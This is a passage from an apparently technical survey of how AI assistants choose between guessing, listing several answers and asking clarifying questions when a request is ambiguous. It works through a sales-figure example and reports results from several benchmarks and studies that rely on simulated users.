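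All the users in these tests were simulated. Nine people checked a sample of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory. But they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore need fewer questions and corrections than the simulated users did.

### Wrong assumptions and wasted questions

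If users can correct mistakes, guessing may reach the right answer as often as asking. Dutta and colleagues compared five strategies in conversations of up to ten turns between GPT-5.4 and their simulated user. The table averages their results over three benchmarks covering general questions, database queries and charts. A "clean" conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

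| Strategy | Final accuracy | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 66.4% | 0.95 | 1.9 | 29.3% |
| Consider whether a question is needed | 67.5% | 0.92 | 1.9 | 31.2% |
| INTENT-SIM | 66.3% | 0.94 | 1.9 | 28.7% |
| Ask whenever there is ambiguity | 63.8% | 0.45 | 3.3 | 23.9% |
| Prompt refined on past mistakes | 67.6% | 0.76 | 2.1 | 38.8% |

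Final accuracy was similar for four of the strategies. Always asking about ambiguity produced the fewest clean conversations, because of the wasted questions described earlier. It was also less accurate than giving no guidance, by 3.7 percentage points on the general questions and 4.5 on the database queries. INTENT-SIM made almost no difference to this newer model.

Guessing did so well partly because the simulated user always noticed a wrong assumption and stated the preference that the model had missed. Real people often fail to do this. In the football study described earlier, viewers corrected only 38 per cent of the system's misreadings, even when it displayed them. If users let errors pass, an assistant that guesses would lose more accuracy than one that asks.

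The refined prompt had the best balance. Dutta and colleagues wrote it by having a coding assistant look for recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations and add instructions to prevent them. For instance, models kept drawing finer distinctions about a point the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something the models had already inferred correctly. The 600 conversations came from the same three benchmarks as the test, so the prompt may help less on other tasks.

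### Precision and recall for questions

A request can contain several ambiguities. "List the top earners" leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings, so an assistant may have to ask about both. Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) score such questions with a version of precision and recall in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*. Recall is the share of a request's ambiguities that the questions uncover, and precision is the share of questions that uncover at least one new ambiguity.

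They compared three prompts for a small model, Qwen3-8B, which asked clarifying questions before a larger model wrote the database query. One prompt instructed it to ask about anything unclear. The other two were checklists that required it to list every potentially ambiguous term first and then work through them. The longer checklist also required it to keep a written record of what each question had settled and to continue until nothing was left open. The table averages the results over six datasets.

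| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about unclear parts | 65.9% | 61.3% | 49.5% |
| Checklist | 57.4% | 69.1% | 52.3% |
| Checklist with record | 28.7% | 69.9% | 52.2% |

Asking questions therefore involves the same tradeoff as listing answers. The shorter checklist found more of the ambiguities and produced more correct queries, but precision fell moderately. The longer one halved precision again, raised recall by less than one point, and didn't improve the queries.

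The sales example gives a rough limit on wasted questions. A question that separates the three periods gains a net 15 points and a wasted one loses 25, so at least five questions in eight (62.5 per cent) must be useful. Only the simplest prompt meets this standard. If asking deducted fewer points, the shorter checklist would meet it too.

Training can improve both precision and recall. After Ghoroghchian and colleagues rewarded the model for combining the two, precision rose from 28.2 to 31.8 per cent and recall from 68.4 to 77.4 per cent, averaged over the six datasets. The share of correct queries rose from 50.4 to 54.6 per cent.

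Asking a question also doesn't help if the model can't do the task even with the answer. On one dataset, the share of correct queries rose from 26 per cent without questions to 67 per cent with them, and to 86 per cent when the model was given every missing detail. On another dataset, with much more complex queries, giving the model every missing detail raised the share only from about 8 to 10 per cent.

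Simulated users can make a poor questioner look good. In one test, the questioner saw a randomly chosen, unrelated request instead of the user's real one. When Gemma-3-27B played the user on one dataset, the questions still received credit for 71 per cent of the ambiguities. A program with fixed rules gave them credit for 13 per cent. The comparison of prompts used the fixed rules, so it is less exposed to this problem.

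### What questions cost users

The 25 points in the sales example are an assumption, and simulated users don't get impatient. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues on advice about everyday decisions is more informative, because its participants were real people. Those who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and reported less need to double-check the advice. They didn't trust the assistant significantly more, and they didn't rate its responses significantly more useful (5.6 out of 7, against 5.4 without questions).

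The questions didn't significantly change how mentally demanding people found it to evaluate the response, either (3.6 with questions and 3.8 without). These ratings don't measure the effort of answering the questions. People may also welcome questions when choosing an apartment, which depends on their preferences, but resent them when they want last quarter's sales figures.

One drawback of asking first is the delay, because a user who gets only a question has nothing to work with until she replies. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an assistant, Wayfinding AI, that reduces this problem by showing its current answer in one column and its clarifying questions in another. For the sales manager, the assistant could give the calendar figure and ask beside it whether she meant another period. She could ignore the question if the figure was the one she wanted.

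### When asking doesn't help

If the manager's instruction runs overnight as part of a scheduled job, nobody is there to reply. Suppose she replies in time with probability r, and the assistant otherwise falls back on the calendar figure. Asking then gains 40r points on average and loses 25, so it is worthwhile only if r is above 0.625. If the assistant delivers nothing until it hears from her, r has to be above 0.85 (100r − 25 must exceed 60). Attaching a default to the question is therefore better, such as "I'll use the calendar quarter unless you tell me otherwise by noon."

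A vague reply, such as "the usual one", may not change the probabilities, so the manager has wasted her time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with simulated users who sometimes gave replies like "Just go with your best guess." When users replied this way one time in five, REVOIR still had the highest answer scores in conversations that ended with the first answer. ReAct's scores fell visibly as these replies became more frequent.

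Mistaken replies are worse, because they can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the manager picks the wrong period with probability e and the assistant acts on her reply, the three-way question has a net value of 15 − 100e, which falls to zero at an error rate of 15 per cent.

When a user answers a clarifying question, an assistant can lower the probability of the other readings without ruling them out. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) do this in *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction*, with an image search that asks questions about requests like "make it more formal". Each answer from the user lowers the probability of images that don't fit it, but never to zero.

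In the sales example, suppose the manager's reply names the reading she meant 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. If she replies "the last 90 days", the probability of that reading rises from 0.1 to only about 0.67, because it was unlikely to begin with. The assistant should still give the 90-day figure, but also state the dates so that she can catch a mistake in her reply.

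Finally, some questions concern differences that don't affect the answer. If the calendar and fiscal quarters happened to coincide, asking which one the manager meant would gain nothing. The question would still look useful if judged by information gain, because the reply would settle which of two likely readings she meant. When the figures are easy to compute, the assistant can avoid such questions by working out all three before deciding whether to ask.

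## Completeness as a property of a response policy

When the assistant asks the sales manager which period she means, its message is incomplete as an output because it contains no sales figure. But once she answers, she gets the right figure, whichever period she names. To credit the assistant for this, we need definitions that cover the whole conversation and every user who might have sent the instruction.

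### Policy soundness and policy completeness

A response policy takes as input the *history*, which is the instruction and everything said since. In the general form that *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses, a policy assigns each history a probability distribution over actions, which here are messages. The policy is deterministic if, for each history, it gives a single action probability 1.

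Suppose a user who meant reading i replies in a fixed way to each message. A deterministic policy then produces exactly one conversation for each reading. Let a *turn* be one message from the user plus the assistant's reply, and let F(i, n) be the answer that this user has after n turns, leaving out anything the assistant has withdrawn. The two properties are:

- *policy completeness* within n turns: for every reasonable reading i, F(i, n) contains a right answer for i
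- *policy soundness* within n turns: for every reasonable reading i, everything in F(i, n) fits i

If every user ends up with exactly one answer, a complete policy is also sound. If the final answer is a list, the policy can be complete without being sound. An assistant that asks questions forever has a sound policy, because it never gives anyone a wrong figure, but the policy is useless because it never gives an answer.

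The table applies the definitions to the sales example, assuming that users reply truthfully.

| Policy | Turns needed for completeness | Sound by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the calendar figure and never change it | Never complete | No |
| List all three figures | 1 | No |
| Ask which of the three periods, then answer | 2 | Yes |
| Ask yes-or-no questions, then answer | 3 | Yes |
| Declare a guess, then correct it | 2, if users object | Yes, if users object |

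### Why asking can achieve both

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, study a controller that decides whether a language model should help, ask or refuse. The controller has to treat situations alike if they give it the same input, and Li and Shen call a group of such situations a cell. One choice can suit a whole cell only if all the situations in it have an acceptable choice in common.

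The same condition explains why asking a clarifying question works. The manager would type the same words whichever of the three periods she meant, and no single figure is right for all three. Her reply to "Which of the three periods?" separates the readings, so the policy can give the right figure for each. A policy that gives one answer per conversation can therefore be complete when users' replies divide the readings into groups that each share a right answer.

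The number of turns depends on how finely each question divides the readings. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) analyses questioning as a version of Twenty Questions. It proves that yes-or-no questions that halve the remaining possibilities each time identify one of 2^k possibilities in exactly k questions, and that no strategy has a better worst case. The earlier example, with three open choices and 12 readings, would take four yes-or-no questions, so the policy would be complete within five turns. Asking one question about each choice would take three questions, so the policy would be complete within four turns.

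Natural questions seldom split the possibilities so evenly. When GPT-4.1 generated questions to identify one of 100 diseases, Cui and colleagues' method needed about 12 questions for the hardest disease. Seven would have been enough if each had split the remaining diseases in half.

The user may also leave before the policy is complete. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, train an assistant with simulated users who stop answering at a point the assistant can't predict. Suppose the policy is complete within three turns, but the sales manager allows only two. She answers one question, "Do you mean the calendar quarter?", and the assistant then gives its best figure. That figure will be right if she meant the calendar or fiscal quarter, but wrong if she meant the last 90 days.

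### Guessing and then correcting

An assistant can also reach completeness by guessing first. For example, it replies "$4.2 million for the calendar quarter, April to June", and the manager says "No, the fiscal quarter". The assistant then gives $4.5 million, so the policy is complete within two turns. If the manager says only "wrong quarter", two readings remain, and the assistant may need a third turn.

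If the assistant chooses an interpretation without saying so, the manager raises no such objection. She says "thanks" whether she meant the fiscal quarter or the calendar quarter. The two conversation histories are identical, so the assistant has no basis for treating them differently, however well it would have handled an objection.

Even when a response declares its guess, the user must notice a mismatch and speak up, which viewers in the football study often failed to do. Lee and colleagues also looked at trials where the system had probably understood the question correctly. They found language of correction in 14.1 per cent of queries about players when the display marked the player the system had assumed, compared with none when the system only spoke. They suggest that people can't check an interpretation that is hidden from them. But when the system had deliberately picked a less likely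 player, the rate was around 10 per cent with or without the markings. These comparisons are weak evidence either way because they involved few trials.

Real users may not object much more often when an assistant is wrong than when it is right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied to a challenge, 19.3 per cent pushed back when a language model judged the assistant to be right and 23.8 per cent when it judged the assistant to be wrong. After an endorsement, the figures were 7.2 and 12.2 per cent. These users were disputing claims, and people may be quicker to correct a misread request. But a policy of guessing and correcting depends on users objecting to errors much more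 often than they did here.

The assistant must also act on the user's objection. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models performed 39 per cent worse on average when an instruction was revealed over several messages than when it was given in full at once, partly because they made early assumptions and then relied on them too heavily. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, observe that models often take a fragmentary follow-up as confirming an assumption when the user meant to correct it. Guessing therefore works best if the assistant states its reading clearly and the user's correction names the right one.

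### Randomised policies

Suppose 1,000 managers send the instruction, and 600 mean the calendar quarter, 300 the fiscal quarter and 100 the last 90 days. An assistant that picks a reading at random, in proportion to its probability, gives about 600 of them the calendar figure, 300 the fiscal figure and 100 the 90-day figure. Its answers cover every reading, in about the same proportions as the managers' intended meanings.

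But the random draw does not depend on who is asking. Only 60 per cent of the 600 managers who want the calendar figure get it, and only 30 per cent of the 300 and 10 per cent of the 100 get the figures they want. The draw therefore satisfies 360 + 90 + 10 = 460 managers, compared with 600 if the assistant always gives the calendar figure. A policy can cover all the readings across a population and still give many people a figure they did not want.

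The same holds for any set of probabilities. The success rate of the proportional draw is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest only when all the possible readings are equally likely. Psychologists call this strategy probability matching, and *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding* (2021) proves that it earns less in a betting task than always choosing the likeliest option.

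A manager could repeat her instruction until the right figure appeared, if she could recognise it. If she meant the last 90 days, and each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of using that reading, she would need 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing the figure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). An assistant that used a new reading each time would produce it within three attempts. A language model's built-in randomness does not reliably vary the reading, since repeated attempts in the SpecBridge tests mostly missed the second one.

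### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Research on how AI systems should handle differing values makes a similar distinction. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a query. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
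- *Steerable pluralism*: given a particular perspective, the model produces a response that faithfully reflects it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If we replace perspectives with readings, Overton pluralism corresponds to a complete list and distributional pluralism to the proportional draw. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for purposes such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, where the mix of answers is what matters. They add that its randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled. The example of the 460 satisfied managers shows why it is also a poor fit for individual requests.

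Steerable pluralism is closest to policy soundness, because once the assistant knows which reading applies, its answer fits that reading. The definition takes the perspective as given, so the assistant still has to identify it, for example by asking a clarifying question or learning from earlier conversations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as steerable pluralism because it steers the model towards one user's values.

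The parallel is limited because the sales manager wants one figure, and the others are useful only until the assistant knows which one that is. Someone who asks about a contested moral question may want to see several perspectives, so an Overton-pluralistic response can be exactly what they need.

### Average and worst-case success

A policy's average success is its success rate on each reading, weighted by that reading's probability, while its worst-case success is its success rate on the reading it serves worst. The table compares four policies that give the sales manager one figure without asking what she meant. The second to fourth columns show how often she gets the right figure under each reading.

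| Policy | Calendar | Fiscal | 90 days | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calendar | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| In proportion to probability | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| Calendar 80%, others 10% each | 80% | 10% | 10% | 52% | 10% |
| All three equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Always giving the calendar figure has the best average, and drawing the three figures equally often has the best worst case. The proportional draw is best by neither measure. The third policy has the same worst case as the proportional draw and a better average.

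A policy can have a high average and still fail some users completely, such as the manager who always means the fiscal quarter. Liu and colleagues argue that models tend to fail such users because, when the conversation leaves the intent unclear, they assume the user means what an "average user" would. They expect larger models to fit that average more closely without serving unusual users any better. They propose adding a second model that rewrites the request using lessons from the user's past conversations, which in effect lengthens the history the policy depends on.

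Li and Shen prove a bound that relates the two criteria. They define regret as the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice for that situation. For any group of situations that must share a choice, let M be the smallest achievable maximum regret and let w be the probability of the rarest situation. The smallest achievable average regret lies between w × M and M. In the sales example, with a regret of 1 for a wrong figure, M is 2/3, w is 0.1 and the smallest average regret is 0.4, which lies between 0.067 and 0.667.

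The lower limit is close to zero when one situation is very rare, so a policy with a small average regret can still do badly in the worst case. If two readings have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, always choosing the first gives an average regret of only 0.01. But no policy that answers without asking can guarantee a success rate above one half under both readings.

The worst-case criterion also has a weakness, because it gives a rare reading as much influence as a common one. Suppose someone wrongly counts the final 25 per cent of the table's entries as a reasonable reading. The best achievable worst case then falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the policy that achieves it gives a quarter of all managers a figure nobody wants.

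Randomness does less harm when it affects only the order of questions. Cui and colleagues give an example with three possibilities in which each yes-or-no question singles out one of them. A fixed order takes one question if the first possibility is the right one and two otherwise. If the first question is chosen at random, the average is 5/3 questions whichever possibility is right, and no policy has a lower worst-case average. For the sales manager, a fixed order that starts with the calendar quarter averages fewer questions, at 1.4. She gets the right figure under either policy.

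Cui and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare their randomised method with one that assumes every item is equally likely. The randomised method needed 7.4 questions for the hardest of 25 cat and dog breeds, compared with 9 for the other method, and 12.2 questions for the hardest of the 100 diseases, compared with 13. In a test on the diseases with another model, the two methods asked a similar number of questions on average. The figures for the randomised method are averages over ten games per item, so a single conversation can run longer.

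### RegretBench

RegretBench is a benchmark that scores policies over whole conversations. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built it from existing collections of ambiguous questions and product searches. Each request has several candidate intents and a list of features that distinguish them, such as whether a question concerns a male or a female contestant. A test runs as follows:

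1. The benchmark draws one intent at random, with equal probability for each candidate, and hides it from the model.
2. The model either answers or asks a question in its own words.
3. A program matches the question to one of the listed features, and a simulated user replies according to the hidden intent.
4. The model can ask up to five questions before it has to answer.

The model's reward is

1 if its final answer matches the hidden intent, otherwise 0 − token cost − penalties

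One penalty grows with the number of tokens the model produces. Others apply when a question matches no listed feature, when the model keeps asking after the intent is clear, when it fails to answer in time, and when the user's reply is vague or contradictory.

Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the model's reward. The planner chooses its questions using the candidate intents and features, which the model doesn't have. Ta and colleagues also report normalised regret, which is about 0 when the model matches the planner, 1 when it does only as well as the best immediate answer, and above 1 when it does worse.

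The table shows selected results for factual questions with a cooperative user.

| Model | Right intent | Questions asked | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

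GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right intent almost equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions and received a much lower reward. K2-V2, which rarely asked questions, identified the right intent only 39.1 per cent of the time.

The extreme result for K2-Think V2 depends heavily on how the benchmark measures token cost. The model asked about 3.5 times as many questions as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its token cost was about 45 times as high, so most of the difference comes from how much text it produced per question. The formula doesn't include the user's effort, so a question that takes her a minute to answer counts the same as an equally long one she can answer with a single word.

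Regret adds little to the ranking of models on these questions. For most models, reward and regret sum to nearly 1, so the planner gets almost the maximum reward and loses very little by asking questions.

Ta and colleagues tested two models with less helpful simulated users.

| Model | User | Right intent | Questions asked | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.566 |
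| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.433 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.565 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.529 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.490 |

Llama and Qwen earned the same reward with cooperative users, but Llama did better with other users. Qwen's reward was 0.165 lower with contradictory users than with cooperative ones. Longer conversations account for 0.09 of this difference, wrong intents for 0.04 and penalties for the rest. With contradictory users, Qwen's normalised regret was almost exactly 1, so its questions gained nothing overall.

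Asking also helped little in product search. Of the three models tested there, Llama 4 Maverick did best, with a normalised regret of 0.99, while Grok 4.1 Fast had 2.01.

### What uniform intents and simulated users leave out

Like the earlier experiments that treated all readings as equally likely, RegretBench makes asking a clarifying question look more valuable than it would be in ordinary use. Ta and colleagues increased this effect by removing requests with one dominant reading, such as what Neymar is known for. With the points used earlier in the sales manager example, asking which of the three periods is meant has a net value of 15 at the actual probabilities and about 42 if all three are equally likely. If the calendar quarter had a probability of 0.9, asking would lose 15 points, but a benchmark with uniform intents would still value it at about 42.

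Equal weights make it harder for a model to neglect rare readings. But the score is still an average, so a policy that always fails one of five intents can reach an 80 per cent success rate. RegretBench also ends the conversation at the first answer and gives credit for a single intent, so it can't measure how well a model would do if it stated its guess and accepted corrections, or if it listed several answers.

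A test of guessing and correcting would be especially sensitive to the choice of simulated user, because a simulator that pushes back more often than real users would make guessing appear safer than it is. Huang compared real WildChat users with five simulators, four of which pushed back more often than the real users. The main one, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back on 21.1 per cent of challenges that a model judged correct and 48.8 per cent of those it judged incorrect, a far larger difference than real users showed. Luna's replies to challenges also claimed that the assistant had misread the request 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for real users. In a sample of 40 such replies from Luna, about half simply insisted on the original request.

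*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States in tests of AI agents. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so we can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant.

Training with simulated users can nevertheless produce policies that help real people. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about details missing from requests for images, rewarding it for the share of hidden details it recovered. They then ran 456 sessions in which 76 people tried to reproduce a reference image. Participants got significantly closer to the image with the trained model than with the original, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. They could compare each result with the reference image, whereas the sales manager has no correct figure to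 check against.

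## Choosing between guessing, listing and asking

To choose between guessing, listing and asking, an assistant can score all three on one scale. Suppose again that a right answer is worth 100 points to the sales manager. Each extra answer in a list subtracts c points for the effort of reading past it, and a question subtracts q points for the effort of replying. The calendar quarter has a probability of 0.6, the fiscal quarter 0.3 and the last 90 days 0.1, so the expected scores are:

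- committing to the calendar quarter: 60
- listing the two quarters: 90 − c
- listing all three periods: 100 − 2c
- asking which of the three she means: 100 − q

These scores assume that the assistant calculates correctly, and that the manager replies truthfully and always finds her own line in a list.

| Extra answer (c) | Question (q) | Commit | List two | List three | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
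| 12 | 25 | 60 | 78 | 76 | 75 | List two |
| 12 | 10 | 60 | 78 | 76 | 90 | Ask |
| 35 | 45 | 60 | 55 | 30 | 55 | Commit |
| 5 | 25 | 60 | 85 | 90 | 75 | List three |

If a right answer saves her a minute, 12 points equal about seven seconds, which might suit someone listening to the reply. The last row uses the smaller penalty from earlier sections, for someone reading at a desk. The third row might describe a manager rushing between meetings who would get a paragraph for each period.

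Adding the fiscal quarter to the list is worthwhile if c is below 30, and adding the last 90 days is worthwhile if c is below 10. A question avoids both the extra lines and the risk of missing her reading, so it is the best choice when

q < 100 × the probability that the best other response misses her reading + c × the number of extra answers in it

For the manager, this gives three thresholds:

- if c is below 10, ask when q is below 2c
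- if c is between 10 and 30, ask when q is below 10 + c
- if c is above 30, ask when q is below 40

In the first row, the assistant should ask only if a question subtracts less than 22 points, so 25 is slightly too much.

### Training one assistant to choose

Berant and colleagues trained a model to make this choice when the penalties arrive with the request. The model's reward for a conversation is

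accuracy − α × the number of questions − β × the number of words in the final answer

Accuracy, scored from 0 to 100, measures how many words the user's final answer shares with the right one. Asking a question or giving a longer answer is worthwhile if it is expected to add more points than it subtracts.

In one of their worked examples, a user asks when the first Harry Potter came out in the United States, which could mean the book or the film. A one-word guess has an expected accuracy of 50, while a list of about 15 words is sure to contain the right year. With α at 10 and β at 0.1, guessing scores 49.9, asking 89.9 and listing 98.5, so the assistant should list. With α at 0.1 and β at 1, guessing scores 49, asking 98.9 and listing 85, so it should ask.

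The model learned from conversations between two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google:

1. A program picks one reading at random, with equal probability for each, and shows it to the copy that plays the user.
2. The simulated user sends only the ambiguous request. The assistant also sees α and β, and decides whether to answer, list or ask.
3. If the assistant asks, the simulated user replies according to her reading, and the assistant then answers or lists.
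4. The simulated user picks out her final answer using only what the assistant told her, and the program scores it.

The assistant could ask at most one question, which leaves four possible sequences of actions: answer, list, ask then answer, and ask then list.

Training on the highest-scoring conversations would teach the model to guess, because an assistant that guesses the calendar quarter gets a perfect score whenever the program happens to pick that reading. For each request and pair of penalties, Berant and colleagues therefore averaged each sequence's reward over all the readings and chose the sequence with the highest average. They then trained the assistant on the best conversation that had followed this sequence for each reading. They repeated the process twice, each time with the newly trained model.

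The averaging made a large difference on AmbigQA. After one round of training, the average reward on ambiguous questions was 2.0 with it and −11.5 without it. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, the two versions scored almost the same (45.8 and 44.8).

The procedure discards conversations with very low accuracy before it calculates the averages, which may have biased the choice towards guessing. In the first round on AmbigQA, this step removed 66 per cent of conversations. These would have included many failed guesses, so guessing may have looked safer than it was.

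### Results on AmbigQA and PACIFIC

The table shows the average reward over nine combinations of α (0, 2 or 20) and β (0.1, 0.7 or 5).

| Strategy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Always list | −46.5 | −25.4 | −21.4 | −4.0 |
| Prompt that explains the reward | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
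| Same, with reasoning first | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Trained to choose | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best sequence chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

The trained assistant beat every fixed strategy and both prompts. Always listing did worst on PACIFIC and on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, partly because a ten-word answer loses 50 points when β is 5.

Some of the gain on AmbigQA comes from better answers rather than better choices about how to respond. When Berant and colleagues trained a model only on direct answers, it scored 3.6 on ambiguous questions and 31.0 on clear ones, compared with 6.6 and 31.4 for the full method. The benefit of choosing is easier to see on PACIFIC, where the document contains the facts the assistant needs. The trained assistant scored 65.7 for accuracy on ambiguous questions there, compared with 52.3 for always answering and 62.7 for always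 asking.

The trained assistant also responded to the penalties. On AmbigQA, it asked questions in 55 per cent of conversations when asking carried no penalty and in 18 per cent when α was 20. It gave lists in 29 per cent when β was 0.1 and in 9 per cent when β was 5. With penalties not used in training, its rates of asking and listing fell between those for the nearest penalties that were. This suggests that developers needn't train it on every value, at least within the range used in training.

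Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, larger models that were given the penalties only in a prompt, were more accurate than the trained assistant on ambiguous questions but earned a much lower reward. As the penalty for asking rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 24 to 50 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction but still gave lists 58 per cent of the time at the highest β. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may handle numerical penalties better.

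The trained assistant adapted less well on individual requests than its overall rates suggest. Berant and colleagues looked at requests where raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether a question was worthwhile, and the assistant made the right change on 45 per cent of them for AmbigQA and 62 per cent for PACIFIC. When they raised β from 0.1 to 5, it correctly added or dropped a list on only 9 per cent for AmbigQA and 14 per cent for PACIFIC.

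### Severe and irreversible mistakes

The reward is the same for every completely wrong answer, which doesn't suit actions well. Suppose the manager says "Delete last quarter's draft invoices", with the same three readings and probabilities. The right deletion is worth 100 points, and asking a question subtracts 45. Listing isn't an option, because deleting the invoices for all three periods would be wrong whichever period she meant.

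If she can restore wrongly deleted files from a bin, a mistake might subtract 10 points. Deleting the calendar quarter's invoices then scores 60 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, slightly more than the 55 for asking. If the deletion is permanent and a mistake subtracts 200, the same guess scores 60 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and the assistant clearly should ask. An assistant that decided by confidence alone would act the same way in both cases, because the probabilities don't change.

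A third option is to archive the files. Suppose this is worth 90 if the assistant picks the right period, because the manager still has to empty the archive, and −10 if it picks the wrong one. Archiving then scores 54 − 4 = 50, a little less than asking while the manager is available. If she isn't, archiving is better than deleting the files permanently or doing nothing, which scores 0.

### Absent users and uncorrected guesses

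The simulated user in Berant and colleagues' training always replies, so the reward doesn't account for the risk that a question goes unanswered. Asking is worthwhile only if the probability of a reply is above about 0.45, given the penalties in the second row of the first table and a list of the two quarters as the fallback.

The training conversations also end with the assistant's first answer, so the simulated user can't correct a wrong guess. Adding the eight-word sentence "I took this to mean April to June" lowers the reward by 8β points and can't raise it. The reward therefore encourages the assistant to choose an interpretation without stating it.

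A declared guess can do well if users correct mistakes. Suppose a correction takes the manager as much effort as answering a question, and a share s of managers who get the wrong figure correct it. At the first row's penalties, a declared guess scores

60 + 0.4 × s × (100 − 25) = 60 + 30s

minus a little for reading the declaration. It beats listing two only if s is above 0.6. In the football study described earlier, viewers corrected 38 per cent of misreadings, which would give a score of about 71. But at the third row's penalties, the same rate gives about 68, so a declaration would improve on the silent guess as long as reading it subtracts less than 8 points.

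### Poor estimates of probability

Berant and colleagues trained the assistant as if all readings were equally likely. In the sales example, an assistant that treated them that way would list all three periods under the first row's penalties. It would average 76 instead of 78, so the mistake makes little difference.

Overconfidence is much worse. If the assistant estimated the three probabilities at 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, it would expect 90 points from committing and 85 from listing two. It would then commit, but would actually average 60 points.

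Listing all three periods scores 76 and asking scores 75, regardless of how probable each reading is. Both are therefore sensible choices when the assistant has little idea which reading is most likely, provided the manager's reading is among the three.

### How people choose

People seem to follow a similar rule in simple cases, but they disagree in borderline ones. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, studied questions about photographs, such as "What shape is this furniture?" They sorted the questions into four levels, mainly by how many objects were large and central enough to be the one the user meant. Three people then chose a response to each of 200 questions, and Jang and Kim compared the majority choice for each question with the response they had assigned to its level.

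| Level | Possible targets | Assigned response | Agreement (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question names one | Answer | 50 |
| 1 | One is obvious from the picture | Answer | 48 |
| 2 | Two or three | List | 32 |
| 3 | Five or more | Ask | 32 |

People sometimes disagreed about whether to list or ask when a picture had three or four plausible targets. Other disagreements arose because some people thought one object was the obvious target. The instructions were to list when there were few targets and to ask when the scene was highly ambiguous, so people without such instructions might agree even less.

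The cost rule produces a similar boundary. If n readings are equally likely, a full list scores 100 − c(n − 1) and a question scores 100 − q. With the first row's penalties, listing three readings scores slightly higher than asking (76 against 75), but listing four scores clearly lower (64 against 75). People who set slightly different penalties would switch from listing to asking at different values of n, so they can reasonably disagree even when they see the same possible targets.

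Models did not follow the levels without training. GPT-5 chose the assigned response on less than 1 per cent of the questions at levels 2 and 3. When the prompt described the strategies, the rates rose only to 11 and 5 per cent. After training on similar examples, a model with three billion parameters reached 82 and 86 per cent. A small model can therefore learn a convention for when to list and when to ask, but many people would set the boundary between the two elsewhere.

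In *INSCIT*, Wu, Parish and colleagues (2022) studied conversations in which workers answered a user's questions by searching Wikipedia and labelled each reply as a direct answer, a clarifying question, a partly relevant answer or no information. Two workers replied independently to each message. When a third person judged their replies equally comprehensive, the replies were of different types 23 per cent of the time.

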